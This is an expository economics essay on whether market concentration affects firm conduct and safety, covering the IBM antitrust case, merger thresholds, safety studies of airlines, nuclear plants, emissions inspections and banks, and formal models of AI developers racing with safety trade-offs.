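Regulation limited entry into banking and bond underwriting at the time, so those results may overstate the effect of concentration in an open market. But two studies of grocery stores, which any company could legally open, also found higher prices where a few chains dominated. Pautler concluded in the early 1980s that neither side had proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. Weiss considered the price studies better evidence for antitrust policy because they measure what customers pay.

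### Both sides of United States v. IBM

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolizing the market for general-purpose computers. The trial began in 1975 and was still under way in January 1982, when William Baxter, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, dropped the case as "without merit". Baxter had sat on the panel that produced the 1968 Neal Report, which proposed breaking up concentrated industries.

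IBM's position rested largely on System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. Unlike earlier machines, they could all run the same software, so a customer could move to a larger one without rewriting its programs. Developing them was an expensive gamble, partly because they made IBM's own older computers obsolete.

Weiss used the case to show how to apply the SCP paradigm. IBM had a very large market share and had earned high profits for years, and there were serious barriers to entry. Customers had programs that would not run on other manufacturers' machines. Most customers also rented their computers, so a new manufacturer had to pay for each machine long before the rent covered its cost. Weiss read these as signs of a monopoly.

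Franklin Fisher, an MIT economist who testified for IBM, thought the same facts showed successful competition. *Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated* (1983), which he later wrote with John McGowan and Joen Greenwood, argues that customers chose IBM because they preferred its computers, and that its profits were the reward for a risky innovation. Fisher considered the market structure endogenous, meaning that IBM's share was a result of its conduct rather than the cause.

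The two sides also disagreed about IBM's market share. The government counted mainly complete general-purpose computer systems, of which IBM had roughly 70 per cent. Fisher and his co-authors preferred a much wider market for electronic data processing, in which IBM had 33 per cent in 1972. IBM alone would contribute 4,900 points to the HHI in the first market, enough to make it highly concentrated, and only about 1,090 in the second. Critics thought Fisher's market was too broad and saw some tension between his claims that IBM's products were superior and that its share was falling.

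High profits were also difficult to interpret. Schmalensee cites work by Fisher and McGowan on why a company's accounts can give a misleading picture of its profitability. For example, accountants usually treat research as an expense in the year it takes place, so the knowledge it produces doesn't appear among the company's assets. Suppose a company has $1 billion of factories and $1 billion of knowledge from research, and earns $200 million a year. Its true return is 10 per cent, but its reported return is 20 per cent. An AI developer whose most valuable asset is what it has learned from training models would present a similar problem.

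The dispute reflected a more general question about how to judge competition in industries that change quickly. Joseph Schumpeter, who according to Panhans was one of Bain's advisers at Harvard, had argued in 1942 that the most important competition comes from new products and technologies. A firm with no rivals today may still behave competitively if it expects someone to make its product obsolete. If Schumpeter was right, a firm's market share reflects its past success and is a poor guide to how much competitive pressure it feels now.

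The computer industry changed a great deal during the case. Other companies sold smaller, cheaper machines to customers who would once have needed a mainframe, and some made mainframes that ran IBM's software. In August 1981 IBM began selling a personal computer, a product hardly imaginable when the government sued. These events fit Fisher's account better than Weiss's, but they don't prove it, because a company threatened with a break-up may compete less aggressively, which could have helped IBM's rivals grow. In 1969, for example, IBM announced that it would start charging separately for software and services, which gave independent software companies a chance to compete. The government withdrew the case, so no court decided between the two accounts.

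### Same number of firms, different conduct

By the early 1980s, economists were replacing the SCP paradigm with game theory. To build a game-theoretic model, an economist has to specify when each firm moves, what it knows and what it can commit to, as well as how many firms there are. Changing any of these assumptions can change the outcome, even if the number of firms stays the same.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example in 1883, when he criticized Cournot. Suppose two firms have costs of $30 a unit, and demand is the same as in the earlier example. If they choose quantities, as Cournot assumed, each sells about 23 units and the price is about $53. Bertrand assumed that they choose prices and that all customers go to the cheaper seller. At a price of $53, either firm could double its sales by charging a cent less. The other would do the same, and the undercutting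 would continue until the price reached $30. The HHI is 5,000 in both models, but Bertrand's two firms make no profit and Cournot's make over $500 each.

Which model fits depends partly on what firms can change quickly. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that if firms first build capacity and then compete on price, the result can be the same as Cournot's. Neither firm can serve the whole market, so undercutting brings in fewer customers than it would without capacity limits.

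The order in which the firms choose their output also matters. If one of the two firms can commit to its output before the other chooses, it will produce 35 units and the other 17.5. The price is then $47.50, lower than when they choose at the same time. But the leader has two thirds of the market, so the HHI is higher, at 5,556. In this example, the more concentrated market has the lower price even though both firms have the same costs.

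*Commitment* also determines whether a firm can keep rivals out. An established firm might threaten to cut its price to zero if anyone enters, but once a rival has entered, carrying out the threat would only lose the firm money. A sensible entrant will ignore the threat unless the firm has done something irreversible that makes retaliation worthwhile, such as building a large factory. *Information* matters because firms often don't know each other's costs. An established firm may set a low price to persuade potential entrants that it is efficient. Schmalensee notes that rational rivals allow for this motive, so on average they aren't fooled, but the firm may still have to keep its price low because a high one would suggest it is inefficient.

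To estimate the intensity of rivalry within a single industry, economists often add a conduct parameter $\lambda_i$ to Cournot's equation:

$$P(Q) + (1+\lambda_i)\,q_i P'(Q) = MC_i$$

If $\lambda_i$ is zero for every firm, the firms behave as Cournot assumed. If it is −1, price equals marginal cost, as under perfect competition. If two equal firms collude perfectly, it is 1, and the price in the example above would be $65. With good data on prices, quantities and costs, a researcher can estimate which of these cases the firms' behaviour most resembles. Nobody has a comparable equation for safety conduct that outsiders could estimate from published data.

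### How much depends on the industry

If market structure largely determined performance, firms in the same industry should earn similar profits. Schmalensee tested this in *Do Markets Differ Much?* (1985). He used 1975 data from a Federal Trade Commission programme that required large manufacturers to report profits for each line of business. His sample covered 1,775 business units belonging to 456 companies in 242 industries.

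Differences between industries explained about 20 per cent of the variation in the units' rates of return. A unit's market share explained less than 1 per cent, and which company owned it explained nothing measurable. About 80 per cent remained unexplained. Schmalensee concluded that industries mattered, but with a single year of data he couldn't tell whether the unexplained part came from lasting differences between competitors or from luck in that year.

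Richard Rumelt's *How Much Does Industry Matter?* (1991) used the same programme's data for 1974 to 1977. In his main sample, stable differences between industries explained only about 8 per cent of the variation, while stable differences between business units explained about 46 per cent. Year-to-year changes within industries explained another 8 per cent, the parent company explained about 1 per cent, and 37 per cent was unexplained. Lasting differences between competitors in the same industry therefore explained several times as much of the variation as lasting differences between industries.

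Rumelt's result favours the strategy account over the structure account, but only for profits. A business unit might do well because of its managers, its patents or a good location, and his method doesn't distinguish between these causes. Safety could depend more on the industry than profits do, for example if a regulator imposes the same rules on every firm. Still, anyone who expects all firms in a concentrated market to be equally careful has to explain why they differ so much in other respects.

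### Why merger law still uses concentration

Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton reviewed this history in *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* (2019). They argue that regressions of prices or profits on concentration across industries cannot show what concentration causes, because demand, costs and firms' decisions determine prices, profits and concentration at the same time. In the first table above, the HHI rises from 2,500 to 3,333 in both cases, but the price rises by $3.50 in one and falls by $4 in the other. A regression that mixed the two kinds of case would produce an average that describes neither. More data would not solve this, and Berry and his co-authors recommend detailed studies of particular industries instead. The same criticism applies to some of the price studies that Weiss relied on.

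Merger law can still use concentration because a merger changes the market in a known way. The merged firm did not gain its larger share by being more efficient, so the efficiency explanation doesn't apply automatically. If two of the four equal firms in the example merged without any savings, the price would rise from $44 to $47.50, just as it would if one firm closed. To keep the price at $44, the merged firm would have to cut its unit cost from $30 to $16. Few mergers save that much, so it is reasonable to ask the companies for evidence of savings.

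Thresholds also have practical advantages. An agency may not have the time or data to estimate a full model of an industry before a deal closes, and companies want to know in advance which deals are likely to be challenged. In 1963, in a case about two Philadelphia banks, the Supreme Court endorsed a presumption against mergers that create very large market shares. In 1982, the year he dropped the IBM case, Baxter issued new merger guidelines that set HHI thresholds at 1,000 and 1,800 points. The agencies raised the upper threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in the guidelines of December 2023, which they kept after the change of administration in 2025.

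The 2023 guidelines also presume harm if the merged firm would have more than 30 per cent of the market and the merger adds more than 100 points to the HHI. The companies can rebut either presumption, for example by showing that entry is easy or that savings from the merger would benefit customers. Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston, in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (2022), found better support for judging mergers by the change in the HHI than by its level. In their models, the cost savings needed to prevent a price increase depend mainly on the change.

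The merger thresholds work better for judging effects on prices than effects on safety, because no comparable calculation shows how much more testing a merged AI developer would have to do to offset the loss of a rival. They also do not apply to internal growth. Two developers with 20 per cent of a market each would exceed the 30 per cent threshold by merging, but either could grow to 40 per cent by training better models without triggering it.

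## Airlines, nuclear plants, vehicle inspection and banks

Bain and his critics argued about prices and profits. Other economists have measured safety, in industries where accidents are common enough to count or where a government keeps detailed records. They disagree about whether competition makes firms safer. Competition or financial pressure seems to have made some firms less careful, while others became safer when they had to compete.

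### Profits and accidents at airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether American airlines had more accidents after less profitable years. She followed 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, because the cost of an accident could lower profits in the year it happens.

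Her model treats accidents as rare random events, whose expected number depends on how much an airline flies and how risky its flights are:

$$E(n_{it}) = D_{it}\,\exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 m_{i,t-1} + \dots)$$

Here $n_{it}$ is the number of accidents airline $i$ has in year $t$, $D_{it}$ is its departures in thousands, and $m_{i,t-1}$ is its margin a year earlier. The dots stand for other influences, such as the length of flights, the airline's experience and whether it flies in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. Rose estimated $\beta_1$ at −0.97. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) would lower the accident rate by about 7 per cent, for example from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

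The estimate is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, so chance could plausibly explain it. But it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This is evidence against the explanation that good managers make an airline both profitable and safe, since management quality would not usually change much from year to year.

The relationship was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the six largest showed no clear effect. Rose also studied incidents, meaning hazardous events that stop short of an accident, between 1981 and 1986. Among small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. Among the largest airlines, higher margins were associated with more reported incidents. This may reflect differences in reporting more than in safety, because careful airlines may report a higher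 fraction of what goes wrong.

Rose suggests several reasons why poor finances might lead to accidents. An airline that can't borrow may put off maintenance or training. One close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, and a reputation for safety helps a company only if it survives. She could not separate these explanations, partly because she had no good data on what airlines spent on safety. In the terms of the SCP paradigm, she had to guess at the airlines' conduct from their performance.

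Other researchers have had mixed results. Several studies from before 1987 found little connection between finances and accidents, but they used small samples. William Evans studied 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 and obtained an estimate almost identical to Rose's. Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, as described by Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Madsen suggests that safety suffers when a company is close to a financial target, because small savings might then be enough to reach it. Madsen and Rose agree about very profitable airlines but disagree about those doing very badly.

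None of this directly tests the effect of competition. The closest thing to a direct test came in 1978, when Congress deregulated the airlines. Until then, the Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled fares and routes. In a separate review, Rose explains why deregulation made people worry about safety. Economists had argued that airlines competed on service because they could not compete on price, so lower fares might mean lower quality, including in ways passengers can't see.

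Accident risk did not rise after 1978. In Rose's data it fell by about 7 per cent a year over the whole period, probably because aircraft and air traffic control improved. A fall of 7.6 points in an airline's margin would thus cancel roughly one year of progress. Deregulation could have made flying slightly less safe than it would otherwise have been without a visible rise in accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set safety standards and inspected airlines after deregulation, and Rose thinks closer supervision may be one reason why profits mattered less to safety at the largest ones. She says her results do not support a case for or against deregulation.

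### When safe plants produce more

For decades, regulated utilities owned all American nuclear reactors and earned a return that depended little on how efficiently they ran the reactors. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices.

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected better management. According to the working-paper version of Catherine Hausman's study (Hausman 2011), supporters of the sales expected companies to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014), found that safety improved on various measures after the sales. The reactors also generated more electricity.

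Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that changed hands with the change at the others:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{sold}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{unsold}}$$

Suppose malfunctions fell from four a year to two at the sold reactors and from four to three at the others. The sold reactors would probably have had one fewer malfunction a year even without the sales, so the estimated effect of the sales is a reduction of one a year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the sales. If buyers picked the worst-run plants because those had the most room for improvement, the method would overstate the effect of the sales.

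The likely reason is that a nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut down. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in $960,000 a day, so closing it for five days of inspection costs $4.8 million. If the inspection removes a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would close the plant for 60 days, it saves $5.8 million on average, which is more than it costs. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the saving is $2.9 million, and an owner who cares only about revenue will keep the plant running. Maximising output therefore also improves safety until further inspections would cost more revenue than they save. Beyond that point, someone has to make the owner take account of the harm to neighbours.

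The sales are an imperfect test of the structure account because they changed several things at once. Reactors got new managers and faced market prices, and their ownership became more concentrated, since few of the utilities had owned more than one or two. The improvement might have come from companies that ran many reactors and could apply the lessons of one to the rest. The United States also had no meltdown in those years, so Hausman's measures can't show directly whether the risk of one changed. In a summary for LSE (2014), she noted that the reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less future revenue to protect.

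### When customers want leniency

Most drivers want their car to pass its emissions test even if it pollutes too much, but a false pass harms the people who breathe the air. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied whether competition encourages firms to break the rules, using data on 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010.

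The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete on price. The fee was also small compared with the repair work a loyal customer might bring. Drivers whose cars had failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After they allowed for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood, one more rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed, this means that roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had about six rivals.

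Stations aren't scattered at random, and those in busy areas might have better mechanics or see different cars. Bennett and colleagues did not observe fraud directly either. They therefore looked for places where the effect should disappear if competition for customers was the cause:

- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, had no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
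- Cheating was easier on older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which come back on only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
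- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, and competition did not raise their pass rates. This fits Spence's point that a firm sets quality for the customers who are closest to leaving.

The difference between older and newer cars is the hardest result to explain in any other way, because better mechanics or different neighbourhoods would not explain why competition suddenly stops mattering for cars built in 2001.

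New stations responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead a "race to the bottom", but their estimates support this only in crowded areas. A new station with no rivals had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established one. By these estimates, it would need at least five nearby rivals to become the more lenient of the two, while the average station had 1.6.

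The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Cheating evidently continued, so licensing is not enough if the authority can't see most of what firms do. The rule about indicators seems to have worked better for newer cars, because it made the test harder to fake.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes similar evidence about car manufacturers. The study it covers compared cars' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the amount of competition. Models with more close substitutes faced more competition, and fiercer competition went with more cheating. Weak competition doesn't guarantee clean cars, though, since some German carmakers colluded to limit how well their emissions technology worked.

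### When failure costs a bank its future

The best-known argument that market power makes firms careful comes from banking. If a bank fails, its owners lose the money they put in and the profits it would have earned in later years. Economists call the present value of those profits the bank's *charter value* or *franchise value*.

Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn it $10 million this year, or risky ones that have an even chance of earning $40 million or ruining it. If the bank fails, an insurer repays the depositors, and the owners get nothing. The risky loans earn the owners $20 million on average, so with no future to protect they will choose them. If the bank has a charter worth $V$, the owners also lose $V$ half of the time, and the safe loans are better when $V$ is more than $20 million. In general, let $G$ be the extra profit from taking a risk and $p$ the added probability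 that it ruins the firm. The firm will be careful if

$$pV > G$$

Competition lowers future profits and hence $V$. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this to explain why American banks got into serious trouble in the 1980s, after decades in which deposit insurance had seemed to work well. The insurance premium did not depend on how much risk a bank took, so depositors and insurers did little to restrain risk-taking. Banks had limited their risks because they had valuable charters to lose, and in Keeley's view competition had eroded that value.

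The working-paper version, Keeley (1988), covers 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured charter value by comparing the market value of a company's assets with their accounting value, reasoning that investors pay more than the accounting value when they expect high profits. *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) reports that Keeley found charter values tended to fall when a state made it easier for banks to open branches within its borders, while easier entry by banks from other states had no statistically significant effect. Keeley then linked lower charter values to riskier assets and less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

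*Banks with Something to Lose* (Rebecca Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) extended the analysis to more than 100 companies from 1986 to 1994. Companies with more franchise value held more capital and had less volatile share prices. They made about as many risky loans as others but spread them more widely. The paper also describes how many thrifts, which specialized in mortgages, had lost both their capital and their franchise value in the 1980s and used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. Taxpayers eventually had to rescue the thrifts' insurance fund.

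Demsetz and colleagues say that franchise value can come from efficiency or long relationships with borrowers as well as from weak competition, and that the first two became relatively more important as states removed the barriers between banking markets. Two banks in the same town can therefore have very different amounts to lose. Furlong and Kwan found that charter values recovered strongly after 1990, even though banks were gaining freedom to expand into each other's states. They attribute the rise partly to greater efficiency and a good economy. If efficiency can make a bank careful, protecting banks from competition might be an expensive way to get the same result.

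Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) made a different argument against the theory in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They called the existing evidence "mixed" and argued that market power can make banks riskier, because a bank with few competitors charges higher interest, which can push borrowers into riskier projects.

Suppose a business borrows $100,000 and can choose between two projects. One returns $130,000 for certain. The other has a 90% chance of returning $132,000 and a 10% chance of returning nothing. If it returns nothing, the business goes bankrupt and the bank loses its loan.

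| Interest rate | Borrower's profit from the safe project | Borrower's average profit from the risky project | Average repayment to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25,000 | $24,300 | $105,000 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $10,800 | $108,000 |

The business chooses the safe project at 5 per cent interest and the risky one at 20 per cent, because at the higher rate it has less to lose if the project fails. The bank still prefers to charge 20 per cent, since it gets back more on average despite the defaults. If competition brought the rate down to 5 per cent, both the business and the bank would be safer.

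In *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2006), Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal argue that earlier results conflicted partly because most studies had a good measure of risk or of competition, but not both. A later version by Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no trade-off between competition and stability, and some sign that competition made banks more willing to lend. Economists have not reached a consensus since. Both mechanisms can operate at once, and which one is stronger may depend on whether the bank or its borrowers have more control over the risk.

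### How AI developers compare

Four conditions explain much of the disagreement between these studies: whether customers want safety, whether failure costs the firm its future profits, whether a regulator can see what the firm does, and whether safety and output rise together.

| | What customers want | What failure costs the firm | Who checks | Safety and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Safety, though they can't easily judge it | Passengers, higher insurance costs | FAA | Partly aligned |
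| Nuclear plants | Electricity | Revenue during shutdowns | Federal nuclear regulator | Aligned for ordinary faults |
| Inspection stations | A pass | A licence, if auditors notice | State auditors | Opposed |
| Banks | Insured depositors care little | The charter | Bank supervisors | Often opposed in the short run |
| AI developers | Reliability, but also fewer refusals | Varies greatly with the kind of harm | Mostly the developers | Aligned for some risks only |

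AI customers resemble both airline passengers and drivers at an inspection station. A company that uses a model to prepare its accounts wants it to make fewer mistakes, and competition should encourage developers to reduce them. But customers want a more lenient model when a safeguard blocks their harmless requests, and so do people with dangerous requests. Competition could therefore make models more reliable while weakening their safeguards against misuse. A study that combined reliability and misuse safeguards in a single safety score might find that competition had no effect.

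The inspection results are even more relevant to outside evaluation, because a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is much like a driver who chooses and pays an inspection station. Bennett and colleagues mention research showing that bond ratings, which issuers pay for, rose after a third rating agency entered the market. More evaluators could likewise mean more lenient evaluations. One remedy would be for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, so that the evaluator doesn't lose its next contract by writing a harsh report.

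Charter value could give AI developers a strong reason to be careful, because investors expect some of them to earn very large profits. But most of these profits are in the future, so a developer may have an enormous charter value and still be short of cash. Keeley's argument suggests that such a developer will be careful, while Rose's results suggest that it may not be.

A second difficulty is that a bank which turns down a risky loan usually keeps its charter, whereas a developer that delays a model might lose its future to a rival. Let $q$ be the probability of that. Being careful is now worth $(1-q)V$ and taking the risk is worth $G + (1-p)V$, so the firm will be careful only if

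$$(p - q)\,V > G$$

Suppose the developer's future is worth $100 billion, and rushing a release would earn $1 billion but add a 2 per cent chance of an accident that ruins the company. If delay carries no danger, the developer should wait, because the added risk costs it $2 billion on average, more than rushing would earn. If delay carries a 3 per cent chance of losing the market for good, it should rush, and doubling the value of its future would strengthen the case for rushing. In this model, market power makes a firm more careful if it also makes the firm's position secure, but the prospect of market power makes firms less careful if they are competing for a monopoly that none of them has yet.

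Even a developer with a secure and valuable future may be unable to pay full damages for the largest harms it could cause. Banks have the same problem, which is one reason governments supervise them and require them to hold capital.

AI also lacks a long record of accidents from which anyone could learn which of these effects is larger. Rose's sample contained about 980 accidents, and her main estimate was still imprecise. Suppose a researcher wanted to compare two groups of firms with the same amount of activity and $n$ accidents in each. The standard error of the percentage difference between them would be roughly

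$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For a difference of 7.4 per cent to be twice its standard error, each group would need about 1,460 accidents. Five AI developers observed for five years give only 25 firm-years and are unlikely to have anywhere near 1,460 serious accidents. A very large effect could be detected with fewer accidents. Researchers could also count near misses, which were about 29 times as common as accidents among the airlines in the 1980s. But the international flights in Rose's data had almost no reported incidents, although they had more accidents than domestic flights. She suspects that airlines reported less of what happened abroad. Counts of AI incidents would have the same weakness unless developers had to report them under common definitions and someone checked the reports.

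The United States also has no agency that licenses frontier models the way the FAA certifies airlines or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Besides setting a minimum standard, a licence that can be withdrawn puts a firm's future profits at risk for conduct that has not yet hurt anyone, or whose harm no court could trace to the firm. In the formula above, this raises $p$ for careless firms, and it lowers $q$ for careful ones if their rivals have to pass the same tests. New York's experience with vehicle inspections suggests that the effect would depend on whether the agency could tell a real pass from a faked one.

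## Formal models of developers competing on safety

There are few serious AI accidents to study, so much of the debate relies on mathematical models. A model can show what has to be true for extra competitors to make AI more dangerous, but not how careful real developers are.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Many later models build on it.

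Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely. Here $e$, which the paper calls enmity, measures hostility between the teams, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

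Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$ and the runner-up lets it win, the runner-up gets $1 - e$ with probability $s$. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below $s - D$, and it then succeeds with about that probability. It will therefore hold back if

$$s(1-e) \geq s - D, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \leq \frac{D}{e}$$

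The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of $D/e$, capped at 1. If it took any more care, the runner-up would prefer to gamble.

When $e = 1$, the runner-up loses nothing by causing a disaster, because it would also get 0 if the leader won. It will drop every precaution if that lets it win, so the leader has to keep its own safety low enough to beat a team that takes none. A leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore sets its safety at only 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80 per cent.

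Unless the leader is completely safe, the runner-up is less careful than the leader by exactly $D$. If the runner-up were any more careful, the leader could add precautions and still win. This fits how people behaved in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, though they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. The model leaves out such reactions because each team chooses only once.

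### Rivals, hostility and technology

To study the effect of the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$. When $\mu$ is high, capability matters much more than skimping on safety. The $n$ capabilities divide the range into $n + 1$ gaps of the same average length, so the top team's expected lead over the second is $\mu/(n+1)$.

If $\mu$ is 1.2, the expected lead is 0.4 with two teams and 0.2 with five. With $e = 1$, the leader's safety at the expected lead equals that lead. If the five teams become half as hostile, so that $e = 0.5$, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which offsets the effect of having three more teams.

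The paper's formula for the average probability of disaster nearly confirms this. It gives 60 per cent for two hostile teams, 80 per cent for five, and 62 per cent for five that are half as hostile. The last figure is slightly above 60 because some leads are larger than the leader needs. When $e$ is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 already allows complete safety, so a larger one doesn't reduce the risk further. Doubling $\mu$ to 2.4 has the same effect as halving $e$, since only the ratio of $\mu$ to $e$ matters when capabilities are public.

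The model represents market structure with $n$ and technology with $\mu$. It can represent less about the strategies of individual firms, because every team has the same $e$ and wants the same things. In the model, two teams in the same position always behave identically, so it can't be evidence that real teams do.

Even within the model, the number of teams, $n$, affects safety only through the lead, $D$. Suppose five developers each have 20 per cent of the market and $e$ is 1. Their capabilities are 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a merged developer keeps the higher capability of the two. A merger between any two of them raises the HHI from 2,000 to 2,800. If the two weakest merge, the lead and safety both stay at 0.2, but if the two strongest merge, both rise to 0.5. In this model, a developer's lead over its rivals is therefore a better guide to the pressure on it than concentration is.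 Some developers' safety policies also refer to this lead.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety. A small cut of $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal at

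$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at 1 if this is more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s = c/(en - e + 1)$, with the same upper limit, so weaker teams take more risk. With $\mu$ at 1.2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 40% | 60% | 60% |
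| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 47% | 36% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 52% | 67% | 62% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals'. This follows from the set-up, since a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take more risk, though the paper calls the result surprising. The last two rows show that teams can be safer when they know everyone's position than when they know only their own.

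Adding teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the probability from about 10 to 22 per cent, because the top two of five teams are likely to be close together.

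Later models differ on whether secrecy lowers risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports research in which revealing capabilities generally lowers risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found another reason for openness, using a model in which two firms can change speed as often as they like. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. No regulator intervenes, and neither firm cares about harm to anyone else.

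Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if they race and by 10 per cent if they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If racing exposes them to a constant risk of disaster, both are better off going slowly when that risk is above 10 per cent a year. Each may still be tempted to race, because a firm that gets ahead takes business from the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, since a firm that pulled ahead would then endanger its own profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

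In the intermediate case, market structure alone does not explain the firms' conduct. The two firms may be reckless or careful even with the same technology and profits. Predicting their conduct requires knowing what they expect of each other.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so abandoning restraint is more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose once and can't react. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so the newer model is more realistic on this point. But it has only two firms, so it can't show whether restraint would last if there were a third.

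### Cheaper computing power

In the race models so far, capability comes from nowhere. Jensen and colleagues assume that developers buy it. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance $p$ and safety $s$:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing power used for each purpose, $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the results improve with more computing power. The most important parameter is $\theta$. A more capable system is harder to make safe if $\theta$ is positive and easier if it is negative. It might be negative for self-driving cars, since few people would buy a fast but dangerous one.

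A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability $s/(1+s)$. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that doesn't win, and a disaster harms everyone.

Cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer only if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$. Suppose a price cut leads two developers to double their spending on both safety and performance. Each developer's safety, $s$, is then multiplied by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both be 0.5, and let each developer start with $s = 4$, so that each avoids a disaster with probability 80 per cent and both do with probability 64 per cent. The probability that both avoid a disaster rises to 68 per cent if $\theta$ is 0.5, but falls to 55 per cent if $\theta$ is 2, because the extra performance then creates more danger than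 the extra safety work removes.

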